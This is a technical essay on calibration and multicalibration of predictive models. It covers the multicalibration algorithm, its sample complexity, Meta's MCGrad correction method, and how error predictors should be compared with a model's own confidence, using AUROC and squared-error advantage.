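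*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) uses the reference class problem to argue against calibration as a standard of fairness. A score of 0.6 is supposed to mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. According to the paper, that would require calibration in every group each person belongs to, which only a perfect predictor achieves. Anyone with a method for finding the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need calibration, so defenders of calibration can't answer the objection by assuming such a method.

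One reply is that data can still refute models of individual probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* notes that we can't measure an individual probability but can compare a model's average prediction over a large group with the data. This also helps when two models disagree. If one gives 1,000 patients a 60% chance of survival and the other gives them 30%, the observed rate will contradict at least one of them, and those patients can become a new group in the collection. In the world with two hidden halves, a model that could tell the halves apart would reveal the errors of the predictor of 0.5 in the same way. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and treats probabilities as constructions of models, so that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". These replies make it reasonable to use a prediction that has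 survived many tests, but Alice still can't learn from them how much her number would change if someone built a better model.

*Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a December 2024 post by Jessica, discusses this missing information. A prediction of 0.5 may mean that the outcome is close to a coin toss, or that the model lacks the knowledge to predict it. A Bayesian statistician can express the difference with a probability distribution over the possible values of p∗(x), but calibration checks only a single number. Jessica accepts that this makes no difference to someone who acts on the prediction alone, but the distribution would still help people communicate what they believe and find out what went wrong when a model fails. However, there is usually nothing to check the distribution against. Jessica cites work by Viktor Bengs and others showing that no loss function rewards a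 model for reporting this kind of uncertainty faithfully, the way squared error rewards honest probabilities.

In a comment on the post, a researcher with a paper on "higher-order calibration" replied that a check is possible when each input can have several independent labels. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a set of X-rays, and two radiologists label each one independently. If every X-ray is ambiguous, with an even chance of either label, the radiologists will agree on about half of them. If half the X-rays clearly show a tumour and half clearly don't, they will agree on all of them. One label per X-ray could not distinguish these cases, because the labels would average 0.5 in both. The check is not possible for five-year survival, because each patient has only one outcome.

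## How is multicalibration achieved, and at what cost?

One can repair the two-group model by changing its prediction from 0.8 to 0.9 in group A and to 0.7 in group B. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turned this kind of repair into a general algorithm, which can start from an existing model or from a prediction of 0.5 for every input. It repeats three steps:

1. Search for a group G and a prediction v such that the members of G with prediction v have label 1 at a rate clearly different from v.
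2. Add the difference to the predictions of those members, so that they match the observed rate.
3. Return to step 1, or stop if no such group and prediction remain.

Real predictions take many slightly different values, so the algorithm sorts them into narrow intervals and treats all predictions in an interval as the same value. It skips intervals that contain very few members of the group.

### Why the corrections come to an end

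A correction in one group can spoil the calibration of another. Suppose groups A and B now overlap, and the model starts by giving 0.5 to everyone:

| Cell | Share of inputs | True rate of label 1 | Start | After correcting A | After correcting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | one third | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A and B | one third | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B only | one third | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
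| Squared error | | | 0.250 | 0.223 | 0.210 |

B starts out calibrated, because half of its members have label 1. Correcting A raises the prediction for the members that A and B share. Only B's members outside A still have prediction 0.5, and 30% of them have label 1, so the algorithm has to correct B too. With thousands of overlapping groups, it isn't obvious that this process ever ends.

The squared error in the last row shows why it does. Let R be the region that the algorithm corrects, m its share of all inputs, and b the average of y − p(x) inside it. Adding b to every prediction in R changes the squared error by

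−2b · E[(y − p(x)) · 1{x ∈ R}] + b² · m = −2b · mb + mb² = −m·b².

Each correction therefore lowers the squared error by m·b². Squared error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm can make only a limited number of corrections of any given size. (If a correction pushes a prediction below 0 or above 1, the algorithm moves it back to the boundary, which lowers the error further.)

In the original two-group example, the squared error starts at 0.16. Correcting A lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, and correcting B lowers it by the same amount. The final error of 0.15 is all noise, since it is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.7 × 0.3.

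For a general bound, suppose the model starts at 0.5 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.25 whatever the labels are. Suppose also that every group contains at least 10% of the inputs, the intervals have width 0.1, and the algorithm corrects only biases of at least 0.1 in intervals that hold at least 1% of a group. Each correction covers at least 0.001 of the inputs and lowers the error by at least 0.00001, so at most 25,000 corrections are possible. This limit doesn't depend on the number of groups.

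The algorithm has to estimate b from data. If the estimate is off by η, the squared error falls by m·(b² − η²), which is still progress if |η| < |b|. The argument also works for a weight function c. If the average of (y − p(x)) · c is g, adding g·c to the predictions lowers the squared error by at least g².

Multicalibration increases squared error little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if the new predictions are also calibrated on the sets of inputs to which the original model gives similar predictions, any large change to that model must be an improvement. The average squared distance from p∗ falls by at least the average squared change in the predictions, minus a small allowance for the tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.01 and intervals of width 0.01, the allowance is 0.05. Changing every prediction by 0.3 gives an average squared change of 0.09, so the average squared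 distance from p∗ would fall by at least 0.04.

The corrected model is larger than the original because it also includes a list of corrections. Each correction adds a fixed amount to the prediction if the input belongs to a certain group and the current prediction lies in a certain interval. Every new input has to go through the whole list in order. The length of the list depends on the tolerance and the size of the smallest group, but not on how complicated p∗ is.

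### Finding a group that fails

The first step of the algorithm, finding a failing group, can be very slow. The simplest search checks every group at every prediction, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are 438,480 ways to define a group by the values of four of them, and small decision trees over the same attributes can define far more. To handle classes this large, the algorithm would have to find a failing group without listing every group.

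Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this is as hard as weak agnostic learning. The learner receives inputs with labels between −1 and 1, and a class C of functions with values −1 and 1. The correlation of a function with the labels is the average of their product. If some function in C has a correlation above ρ, a (ρ, τ)-weak agnostic learner must return a function h, with values from −1 to 1, whose correlation is above τ. The learner is agnostic because it does not assume that any function in C explains the labels well. It is weak because τ may be much smaller than ρ, and h need not belong to C.

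The multicalibration algorithm can use a weak agnostic learner to search for groups where its predictions are off. For a prediction v, the algorithm first makes sure that v is right on average over all inputs with that prediction. It then labels each of those inputs (y − v)/2 and every other input 0. If v is too low for some group G, the function that is 1 on G and −1 elsewhere correlates with these labels, and if v is too high, the function correlates with their negatives. In either case, the learner returns a function h. Even if h doesn't correspond to any group, shifting the predictions at v by a small multiple of h lowers the squared error by an amount of order τ², so the algorithm needs only a limited number of searches.

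Conversely, a fast method for multicalibration gives a weak agnostic learner. The learner treats the labels as outcomes, trains a predictor that is multicalibrated on the large groups defined by C, and answers 1 where the prediction is positive and −1 where it is negative. Suppose a function in C correlates with the labels. If the labels are mostly positive or mostly negative, or if the function picks out only a tiny group, a constant answer already correlates with the labels. Otherwise, the function must pick out a large group whose average label is well above zero. Multicalibration then forces the predictions in that group to follow the labels, and the learner's answers have a correlation with the labels of at least ρ/4 − 4α. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.005, that is 0.03.

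Computer scientists consider agnostic learning very hard in general. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any general method must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. Practical methods therefore use learners that often work well but aren't guaranteed to, such as decision trees fitted to the model's errors.

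Measuring the multicalibration error of a finished predictor can be harder than training a multicalibrated one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows this for the worst group-weighted ECE. A group's gap at each predicted value can be positive or negative, and the obvious method searches for the worst group once for every combination of signs. This takes 1,024 searches for a predictor with ten values and more than 10³⁰ for one with a hundred. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can closely approximate this error for every class, including some classes in which each search is fast. The training algorithm avoids the problem because it never needs to compute a group's total error across the predicted values.

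A regulator checking someone else's predictor could instead measure swap multicalibration error, a stricter quantity that allows a different group for each predicted value. Measuring it takes only two searches per value, or 200 for a predictor with a hundred values. A predictor with low swap error also has low ordinary multicalibration error.

### How many labelled examples?

The algorithm chooses which regions to examine based on earlier corrections, so if it uses the same data throughout, it may eventually start correcting accidents of the sample. Drawing new data for every correction would be safe but wasteful. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead have the algorithm submit its current prediction for a region to a procedure that holds the data. If the prediction is close to the observed rate, the procedure only confirms this. Otherwise it returns an estimate of the rate with random noise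 added. The algorithm can safely reuse one sample because the m·b² argument limits how many estimates the procedure has to return, and the noise keeps any single record from having much influence on the answers.

Researchers have since proposed many other algorithms, with guarantees stated in different error measures. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, from April 2026, converts these guarantees to a single measure, the worst group-weighted ECE, ε. In this measure, the guarantee for the 2018 algorithm requires about ε⁻⁷ labelled examples. The paper proves that the best possible method needs about ε⁻³, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε. Plain calibration needs only about ε⁻², because a method can simply estimate the overall rate of label 1 and predict it for everyone.

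| Goal or method | Examples needed | With ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | ε⁻² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | ε⁻³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration, 2018 guarantee | ε⁻⁷ | 1.28 billion |

The last figure is the amount of data that the proof guarantees is enough, and the 2018 algorithm may need far less on real problems. But the ε⁻³ figure is a lower limit, because for some problems no method can succeed with substantially fewer examples.

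In these problems, the inputs are about 1/ε equally common points on a line, and the true probability of label 1 rises from each point to the next. For any given prediction, the true probability is therefore below the prediction on one side of some threshold and above it on the other. The groups are few, but combinations of them can approximate every such threshold, so a predictor that is wrong at many points will be miscalibrated on at least one group. A multicalibrated predictor must therefore be within about ε of the true probability at most points. Each point takes about ε⁻² examples, as in plain calibration, so all 1/ε points together take about ε⁻³ examples.

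This difficulty does not arise with a fixed number of groups, because one can estimate the rate of label 1 separately in each of the at most 2ᵏ cells that k groups produce. This takes about 2ᵏ · ε⁻² examples, which grows no faster than ε⁻² for fixed k. But for ε = 0.05, four overlapping groups would need about 6,400 examples by this method, and five would need 12,800, more than the 8,000 given by the general rate.

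Because this measure weights groups by their size, small groups require much more data. Guaranteeing an ECE of 0.05 inside a group with 1% of the inputs would require ε = 0.0005, for which ε⁻³ is 8 billion. Someone who cares about one such group would do better to collect more data from it.

These rates also assume that the learner can go through all the groups one by one. Okoroafor studies learners that can access the groups only through a search procedure, which returns the group that best fits a weighted sample. The number of examples they need depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that the groups can divide in every possible way. With unlimited computation, they need about ε⁻³ + d · ε⁻² examples. With a reasonable number of searches, Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d · ε⁻³, and for a wide range of d no such learner can do substantially better.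 For ε = 0.05 and d = 400, the two figures are 168,000 and 3.2 million, so the faster algorithm needs about 19 times as many examples.

The algorithm that first reached ε⁻³ produces a randomised predictor, which may give the same patient a different probability each time. Drawing a number for each input once and then keeping it can break calibration, as Noarov and Roth (2026) show with an example in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. The example has two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. For the first, the predictor gives 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it gives 2/3 two thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because the label is 1 in one third of the cases that receive 1/3 and in two thirds of those that receive 2/3. But if each input keeps one of the two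 numbers permanently, the ECE is at least 1/6.

The problem arises only for inputs that occur often. When every input is rare, as with photographs, the effects of the fixed draws average out. When an input is very common, one can estimate its rate of label 1 directly. At the optimal sample size, neither averaging nor direct estimation works for inputs that each make up between about ε³ and ε of the data, or between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 20 for ε = 0.05. Noarov and Roth solve this by computing a confidence interval for each input's rate and allowing only predictions near that interval. The interval is narrower for inputs that have appeared more often, so their predictions can vary less and fixing the draws does little harm. The resulting predictor gives the same input the same probability every time and still needs only about ε⁻³ examples.

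Calibrated multiaccuracy needs somewhat fewer examples than full multicalibration, but it can miss overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that, for a moderate number of groups, it needs about ε^(−5/2) examples with a randomised predictor and ε^(−8/3) with an ordinary one. For ε = 0.05, these are about 1,800 and 2,900 examples, compared with 8,000 for full multicalibration. This reduction may not justify the weaker guarantee for someone who wants to rely on the confidence.

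Forecasting more than a single probability takes more examples. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), calibrating k linked quantities together, such as a mean and a variance, takes about ε^(−(k+2)) examples when k is at least 2. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* shows how to estimate and correct multicalibration error when labels are scarce, using weaker data such as known positive cases combined with unlabelled ones.

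### Does ordinary training already achieve it?

Most models are trained to minimise a loss such as squared error, without regard to groups. If correcting any multicalibration failure lowers squared error, a model that has already minimised it should have no failures left, provided that type of model can represent the corrected predictions. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve, often cannot, and the best logistic regression for a problem may not even be calibrated overall.

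*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that minimizing squared loss is mostly enough to make large neural networks multicalibrated. Suppose a network with n nodes has a multicalibration error of g, revealed by a function c that a network with k nodes can compute from the input and the prediction. Adding g·c to the predictions gives a network with only k + 2 more nodes and a squared loss at least g² lower.

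Suppose that increasing the network's size from n to n + k + 2 nodes lowers the best achievable squared error by at most α, and that training comes within δ of the best squared error for n nodes. Then g² is at most α + δ, so the multicalibration error is at most √(α + δ). The first assumption can fail for some sizes n. But squared error can fall by at most 1 in total as networks grow, so there are at most (k + 2)/α sizes where the assumption fails.

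For witnesses with up to 100 nodes and α = δ = 0.005, the multicalibration error is at most 0.1 for all but 20,400 sizes. These exceptions are a small share of the sizes up to ten million, but an error of 0.1 is a weak guarantee because it allows any gap in a group with 10% of the inputs. Reducing the error to 0.01 would require training to come within 0.00005 of the best possible squared error, and there could be about two million exceptions. Błasiok and colleagues also show that adding a small penalty for size to the loss eliminates the exceptions.

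The theorem doesn't require the network to be close to p∗, which makes it much stronger than earlier similar results. But it concerns the expected error over the whole population, not the error on a training set, and it assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network. Błasiok and colleagues prove nothing about stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, and warn against reading the result as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". The result does suggest that extra correction should help most when the model is too simple, or too poorly trained, to be multicalibrated without it.

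### Correction with boosted trees

*MCGrad*, developed mainly at Meta, corrects a finished model without needing a list of groups. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before. The trees receive the input's features and the model's prediction, so a branch can isolate, for example, people over 65 with predictions between 0.7 and 0.8. The 2018 algorithm corrects the same kind of region. The corrections change the predictions and therefore the regions, so MCGrad repeats the process with the new predictions as a feature. It stops when the loss on separate validation data no longer falls, and if the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

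The researchers tested MCGrad on 11 tabular datasets, starting from a logistic regression. They took one set of groups, and the code for the 2018 algorithm, from an earlier study by Hansen and colleagues (2024). That set has fewer than 15 groups per dataset. A second, much larger set contained combinations of features that no user had listed. The table gives the average reduction in a normalised worst-group error:

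| Method | Listed groups | Larger set of groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
| Boosted trees that are given the listed groups | 51% | 11.9% |
| 2018 algorithm | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |

The two methods that rely on a list did much better on the listed groups than on the others, as expected, since their guarantee covers only listed groups. Isotonic regression recalibrates the model as a whole, without using groups, so its 16% is the share of the error in the listed groups that ordinary calibration can remove.

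On the larger set of groups, the 2018 algorithm increased the error on four of the 11 datasets. It also lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of how well the model finds positive cases, by 5% on average. These results show how easily a correction can fit noise in the data. They are consistent with the m·b² argument, which assumes that the algorithm is given the true bias in each region. MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8% on a dataset of medical visits, where the logistic regression showed little sign of miscalibration.

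The two algorithms differ even more in speed. With 1,000 groups, the 2018 algorithm took about 5,000 microseconds per prediction and MCGrad took about 20. MCGrad is faster because it doesn't have to check membership in each group.

Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores with a single curve, on 24, and Meta adopted it for those. On a second platform, the researchers evaluated 120 models with and without MCGrad. The ECE improved for 86% of them, with a median reduction of 54%. The log loss, another standard score for probabilities, improved for 88.7%. But for the worst tenth of the models, the ECE rose by at least 7.6%. The researchers examined some of these cases and found mostly mistakes in how engineers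 had set up the training and test data.

These production figures measure overall performance, not calibration within groups, so they show that the method is useful to Meta but not that the models became multicalibrated. Part of the gain may come from the extra trees, which can capture patterns that the original model missed. MCGrad's stopping rule also uses the loss over all inputs, so training could stop while a small group is still miscalibrated.

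MCGrad's designers had not proved that the algorithm converges. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that it does under certain conditions. In each round, a full correction removes all the average error on the training data in the regions defined by the previous predictions, so any remaining error must come from the change in the predictions since then. If the changes shrink, so does the multicalibration error. The paper also shows that the smallest change among the first T rounds is at most a constant divided by √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. This requires each round to find nearly the best combination of trees. Otherwise, the error may stop falling at a level that depends on how far each round is from the best.

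More rounds also increase the risk of overfitting, and experiments by Haimovich and colleagues confirm that stopping early is necessary. For new data, they prove an error bound of order (q/n)^(1/6) for the log loss, where n is the number of examples and q is the number of different trees or other simple functions available. The bound requires these functions to change gradually with the prediction, which trees with sharp splits do not, and the number of rounds must grow like (n/q)^(1/3). With a million examples per function, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives about 100 rounds and a bound of around 0.1. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data, compared with eight times at the optimal rate, where the data needed for an error of ε grows as ε⁻³.

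## What must a predictor of the model's errors beat?

A hospital that can't retrain a vendor's model can still train a second model to estimate where the first one goes wrong. It needs past cases with the 0–1 error e of each answer. The second model, called an error predictor, is a function g that takes features φ of a case and estimates the chance that the first model errs on it. The hospital can train g by ordinary regression, which minimizes the mean squared difference between g and e. The best possible g returns E[e | φ], the true error rate among all cases with the same features.

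The record should contain only cases from outside the first model's training data, because a large network can get nearly all of its training cases right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trained an image classifier on 80% of their training pictures and kept the other 20% for the error predictor, a small network whose input was the 512 numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer.

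### The self-estimate

A model's confidence s(x) already implies an estimate of the model's error, 1 − s(x). If label 1 really occurred with probability p(x), the predicted label would be wrong with probability 1 − s(x). Gollakota and colleagues use a self-estimate of this kind as their baseline and call it the self-entropy predictor. Anyone who can see the confidence can compute this estimate, so a second model that estimates a 20% chance of error wherever the confidence is 0.8 adds nothing. Similarly, weather forecasters credit a forecast with skill only if it does better than a simple reference, such as the historical average.

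Rabanser and Papernot define the baseline slightly differently, as the average error among cases with the same model output, which they say equals the smaller of p and 1 − p. This holds only if the model is calibrated. In the earlier example of an overconfident model on 1,000 inputs, answers with confidence 0.9 were right 80% of the time, so the self-estimate is 0.1 but the average error is 0.2. A second model that learned only the actual error rate at each confidence level would predict errors better than 1 − s but no better than the average error. Their experiments use 1 − s, so their measurements also include the effect of ordinary miscalibration.

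### Advantage

The advantage of an error predictor is the squared error of the self-estimate minus the squared error of the error predictor:

advantage = E[(e − (1 − s(x)))²] − E[(e − g)²].

In the two-group example, the model has confidence 0.8 on every input but errs on 10% of group A and 30% of group B. An error predictor with access to group membership can assign an error probability of 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B.

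| | Error rate | Squared error of the self-estimate | Squared error of the error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Group B | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| All inputs | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

In group A, for instance, the self-estimate of 0.2 has a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64 on the 10% of answers that are wrong and 0.2² = 0.04 on the rest, for an average of 0.10. Over all inputs, the advantage is 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01.

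The improvement is small because the remaining 0.15 is noise that knowing the group can't remove, but its effect on decisions can be large. With the error predictor, the clinic that wants a second reader for cases with more than a 25% chance of error would send that reader all of group B instead of none. Group B makes up half of the cases and contains three quarters of the errors.

Noise affects both estimates equally, so it cancels. If r is the true error rate given everything that g and s depend on, then

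advantage = E[(r − (1 − s))²] − E[(r − g)²].

The advantage therefore measures how much closer g is to the true error rate than the self-estimate is. An error predictor that gives 0.15 in A and 0.25 in B is off by 0.05 in each group, so its advantage is 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. One that swaps the groups, giving 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B, has an advantage of 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. The advantage is largest when g equals r, where it equals the first term.

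This largest advantage is the sum of two parts. The first, calibration loss, is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over all inputs. A second model could remove it using the confidence alone. For the overconfident model on 1,000 inputs, it is 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0035. The second part, grouping loss, comes from differences in accuracy among cases with the same confidence. The two-group model has no calibration loss, so its 0.01 is all grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, an image classifier, had a larger grouping loss than calibration loss, so an error predictor for it would gain more from using the images than from rescaling the confidence. For the computer-security answers that Fedorova and colleagues split by chain of thought, correcting the self-estimate by each group's average gap would give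 an advantage of about 0.04.

Differences this small are easy to miss with a small test set. In the two-group example, the standard error of the measured advantage with 100 test cases is about 0.008, nearly as large as the advantage itself. With 1,000 cases, it falls to about 0.0025.

Rabanser and Papernot measured how the advantage over ordinary confidence changed as their classifiers trained. It hardly moved on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of ten kinds of object, but grew considerably on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds, and on a set of car pictures. They take the flat curve on CIFAR-10 as a sign that the confidence already captures most of the available information. But they plot the change since the first pass through the training data, so a flat curve shows only that the advantage stayed where it started, which need not have been zero.

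### What the error predictor can see

Whether an error predictor can beat the model's confidence depends on what information the predictor has. Gollakota and colleagues classify error predictors by the same levels of information as weight functions, and prove that an error predictor can have an advantage only when the matching kind of calibration fails.

| Information available to the error predictor | Matching condition on the model |
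|---|---|
| The prediction p(x) only | Calibration |
| Also the input | Multicalibration |
| Also the model's internal representations | Multicalibration with weight functions that can use those representations |
| Also outside information | Multicalibration with weight functions that can use that information |

Even without the input, the prediction p carries more information than the confidence, which is 0.8 for both p = 0.8 and p = 0.2. If these two predictions are equally common, and the model is right 90% of the time for one and 70% for the other, the confidence is calibrated, but an error predictor given p still has an advantage of 0.01. In the two-group example, p is 0.8 everywhere, so an error predictor given only p must make the same estimate for every input. The best such estimate is 0.2, which is the self-estimate, so an error predictor needs the input to do better.

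Gollakota and colleagues point out that access to the model's internal representations matters mostly when the error predictor is too simple to recompute them from the input. If telling group A from group B takes a complicated analysis of an X-ray, a small error predictor may fail when given the pixels but succeed when given the output of the network's last layers.

A predictor with outside information can beat even the best possible model of the input. Suppose a doctor's notes divide group B into two halves, with error rates of 0.1 and 0.5. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the X-rays gives 0.7 in B, so its self-estimate of error there is 0.3. A second model that reads the notes is closer to the true error rate by 0.2 on every case in B, an advantage of 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. More training on X-rays alone would not remove this advantage.

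A model's internal representations may be no more informative about its own errors than another model's representations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activations for the question or those of a different model reading the same question. On mathematics problems, the model's own activations gave no better predictions than another model's. The same was true on factual questions for two of the three models tested.

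Part of the reason is that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, with about 80% agreement on the factual sets and 75% on the mathematical ones. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations gave somewhat better predictions than another model's on factual questions, but still not on mathematics. Much of what such classifiers learn is therefore question difficulty, which another model's activations also reflect. The study compares the classifiers only with each other, not with the model's confidence, so it does not show whether any of them predicts errors better than that confidence does.

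### Predictable errors and accurate estimates

Someone who reports that a second model "predicts errors" may mean that the first model's errors follow a pattern, that the second model's estimates have a low squared error, or that those estimates improve on the first model's self-estimate. Any of these can be true without the others.

A model that gives 0.5 to every flip of a fair coin gets half of its answers wrong, so its self-estimate of 0.5 is correct. Nobody can tell in advance which flips it will get wrong, so its squared error of 0.25 is all noise and no error predictor can do better. If the model's confidence were 0.9 on every flip, its errors would be just as unpredictable, but its self-estimate of 0.1 would have a squared error of 0.41. A second model that always gave 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25, which is 0.16 lower.

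The usual measure of how well estimates separate wrong answers from right ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For an error predictor, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher error estimate than a randomly chosen right answer, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong answer ranks above every right one. Here are five invented models, each with the best error predictor for it:

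| Model | Best error estimates | AUROC | Squared error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, confidence 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coin flips, confidence 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Right 99% of the time on every kind of input, confidence 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Half easy questions with confidence 0.99, half coin flips with confidence 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0 |
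| The two-group model | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The error predictor for the model that is right 99% of the time has by far the lowest squared error, but it only repeats that model's self-estimate. The model that answers easy questions and coin flips has the most predictable errors, since 98% of them occur on the coin flips. But its confidence already separates the two kinds of question, so a second model cannot improve the prediction.

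### AUROC against advantage

An error predictor's high AUROC means little without the AUROC of the model's own output for comparison. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small language models whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them invalid, followed from its premises. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered yes every time, so its errors were exactly the invalid conclusions. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

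This might suggest that the model had internal knowledge that was missing from its output. But language models compute a score for each possible next word, and the difference between the scores for yes and no already had an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. An error predictor restricted to the model's output could thus have found most of the errors. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier reached 0.989 and the difference in scores 0.980. (These two figures concern the validity of the conclusions, which for the larger model is no longer the same as its errors.)

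AUROC also depends only on the order of the estimates, so any strictly increasing change of scale leaves it the same, as *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) points out. In the two-group example, an error predictor that gives 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B has the same AUROC of 0.66 as the correct estimates of 0.1 and 0.3, but its squared error is 0.41, so its advantage is −0.25. Ignoring scale is useful for some purposes. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the confidences that language models state are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative.

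In practice, one estimate can order answers better while another is better scaled. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that Anthropic's Sonnet states with its answers to 99 trivia questions with P(True), a probability obtained afterwards that the answer is true. P(True) had the higher AUROC, 0.959 against 0.937, but also the higher squared error, 0.0611 against 0.0491, so its advantage over the stated confidence as an error predictor would be −0.012. Both differences are uncertain with so few questions. The squared errors differ by only about 1.2 in total, and a single question can account for up to 1.

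If an error predictor has a higher AUROC than the model's own confidence on the same cases, that is still a useful sign, provided the difference isn't due to chance. If the self-estimate were the true error rate given both the confidence and the error predictor, no other ranking based on the two could have a higher AUROC. The higher AUROC therefore implies that some function of the two has an advantage, even if the error predictor has none by itself. Finding that function takes more data, and simply combining the scores may not find it. For Sonnet, the combined score in the study had a lower AUROC and a higher squared error than either P(True) or the stated confidence.

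## Why does beating the confidence reveal a multicalibration failure?

If a model answers with confidence 0.8, its self-estimate puts the chance of error at 0.2. When the answer is wrong, the self-estimate is 0.8 too low and the confidence is 0.8 too high. When the answer is right, the self-estimate is 0.2 too high and the confidence is 0.2 too low. To write this as a formula, let a be 1 if the predicted label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that a = 1 − e. Then

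e − (1 − s) = s − a.

The self-estimate's mistake about the error therefore always equals the confidence's mistake about correctness. An error predictor improves on the self-estimate by predicting the self-estimate's mistake, and multicalibration fails when some weight function is correlated with the confidence's mistake. The proof by Gollakota and colleagues that beating the self-estimate and failing multicalibration go together uses little beyond this identity.

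### From an advantage to a witness

Let g be an error predictor with values from 0 to 1, and let δ = g − (1 − s) be the amount by which it raises or lowers the self-estimate. The mistake of g is then e − g = (e − 1 + s) − δ. Squaring both mistakes and subtracting gives the advantage, the amount by which g lowers the squared error:

advantage = 2 · E[δ · (e − 1 + s)] − E[δ²].

The first term is positive if g mostly raises the estimate where the model is overconfident and lowers it where the model is underconfident. The second term is a cost that grows with the size of the changes. If the advantage is α, rearranging gives

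E[δ · (e − 1 + s)] = (α + E[δ²]) / 2 ≥ α/2.

Since g and 1 − s both lie between 0 and 1, δ lies between −1 and 1, so it is a weight function. The left-hand side is the average of (s − a) · δ by the identity. One subtraction therefore turns an error predictor with advantage α into a witness, of size at least α/2, to a multicalibration failure of the confidence.

In the two-group example, the confidence is 0.8 everywhere, and the best error predictor gives 0.1 in group A and 0.3 in group B, so δ is −0.1 in A and 0.1 in B. The average of e − 1 + s is also −0.1 in A and 0.1 in B. Its product with δ therefore averages 0.01, and the advantage is 2 × 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.01. This guarantees a witness of size 0.005, and δ itself is a witness of size 0.01. Because the absolute value of δ never exceeds 0.1, multiplying δ by ten still gives a weight function, and the witness then has size 0.1. The same calculation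 for the computer-security answers that Fedorova and colleagues split by chain of thought gives a witness of size about 0.19.

### From a witness to an advantage

Now suppose an auditor has found a weight function c for which the average of c · (e − 1 + s) is β, with β above 0. (If the average is negative, the auditor can use −c.) Adding a small multiple of c to the self-estimate gives the error predictor

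g = 1 − s + βc,

with any value below 0 raised to 0 and any value above 1 lowered to 1. These adjustments can only help, because the error itself is 0 or 1. Putting δ = βc into the formula for the advantage gives

advantage ≥ 2β · β − β² · E[c²] ≥ β²,

since c² is never above 1. In the two-group example, c is −1 in A and 1 in B, and β is 0.1. The resulting error predictor gives 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B, and its advantage is exactly β² = 0.01.

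Using the multiple β keeps the proof short but doesn't always give the largest advantage. With a multiple t, the advantage is 2tβ − t² · E[c²] before any adjustment at 0 and 1. This is largest at t = β / E[c²], where it equals β² / E[c²]. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove a bound of this sharper form for predicting the label itself.

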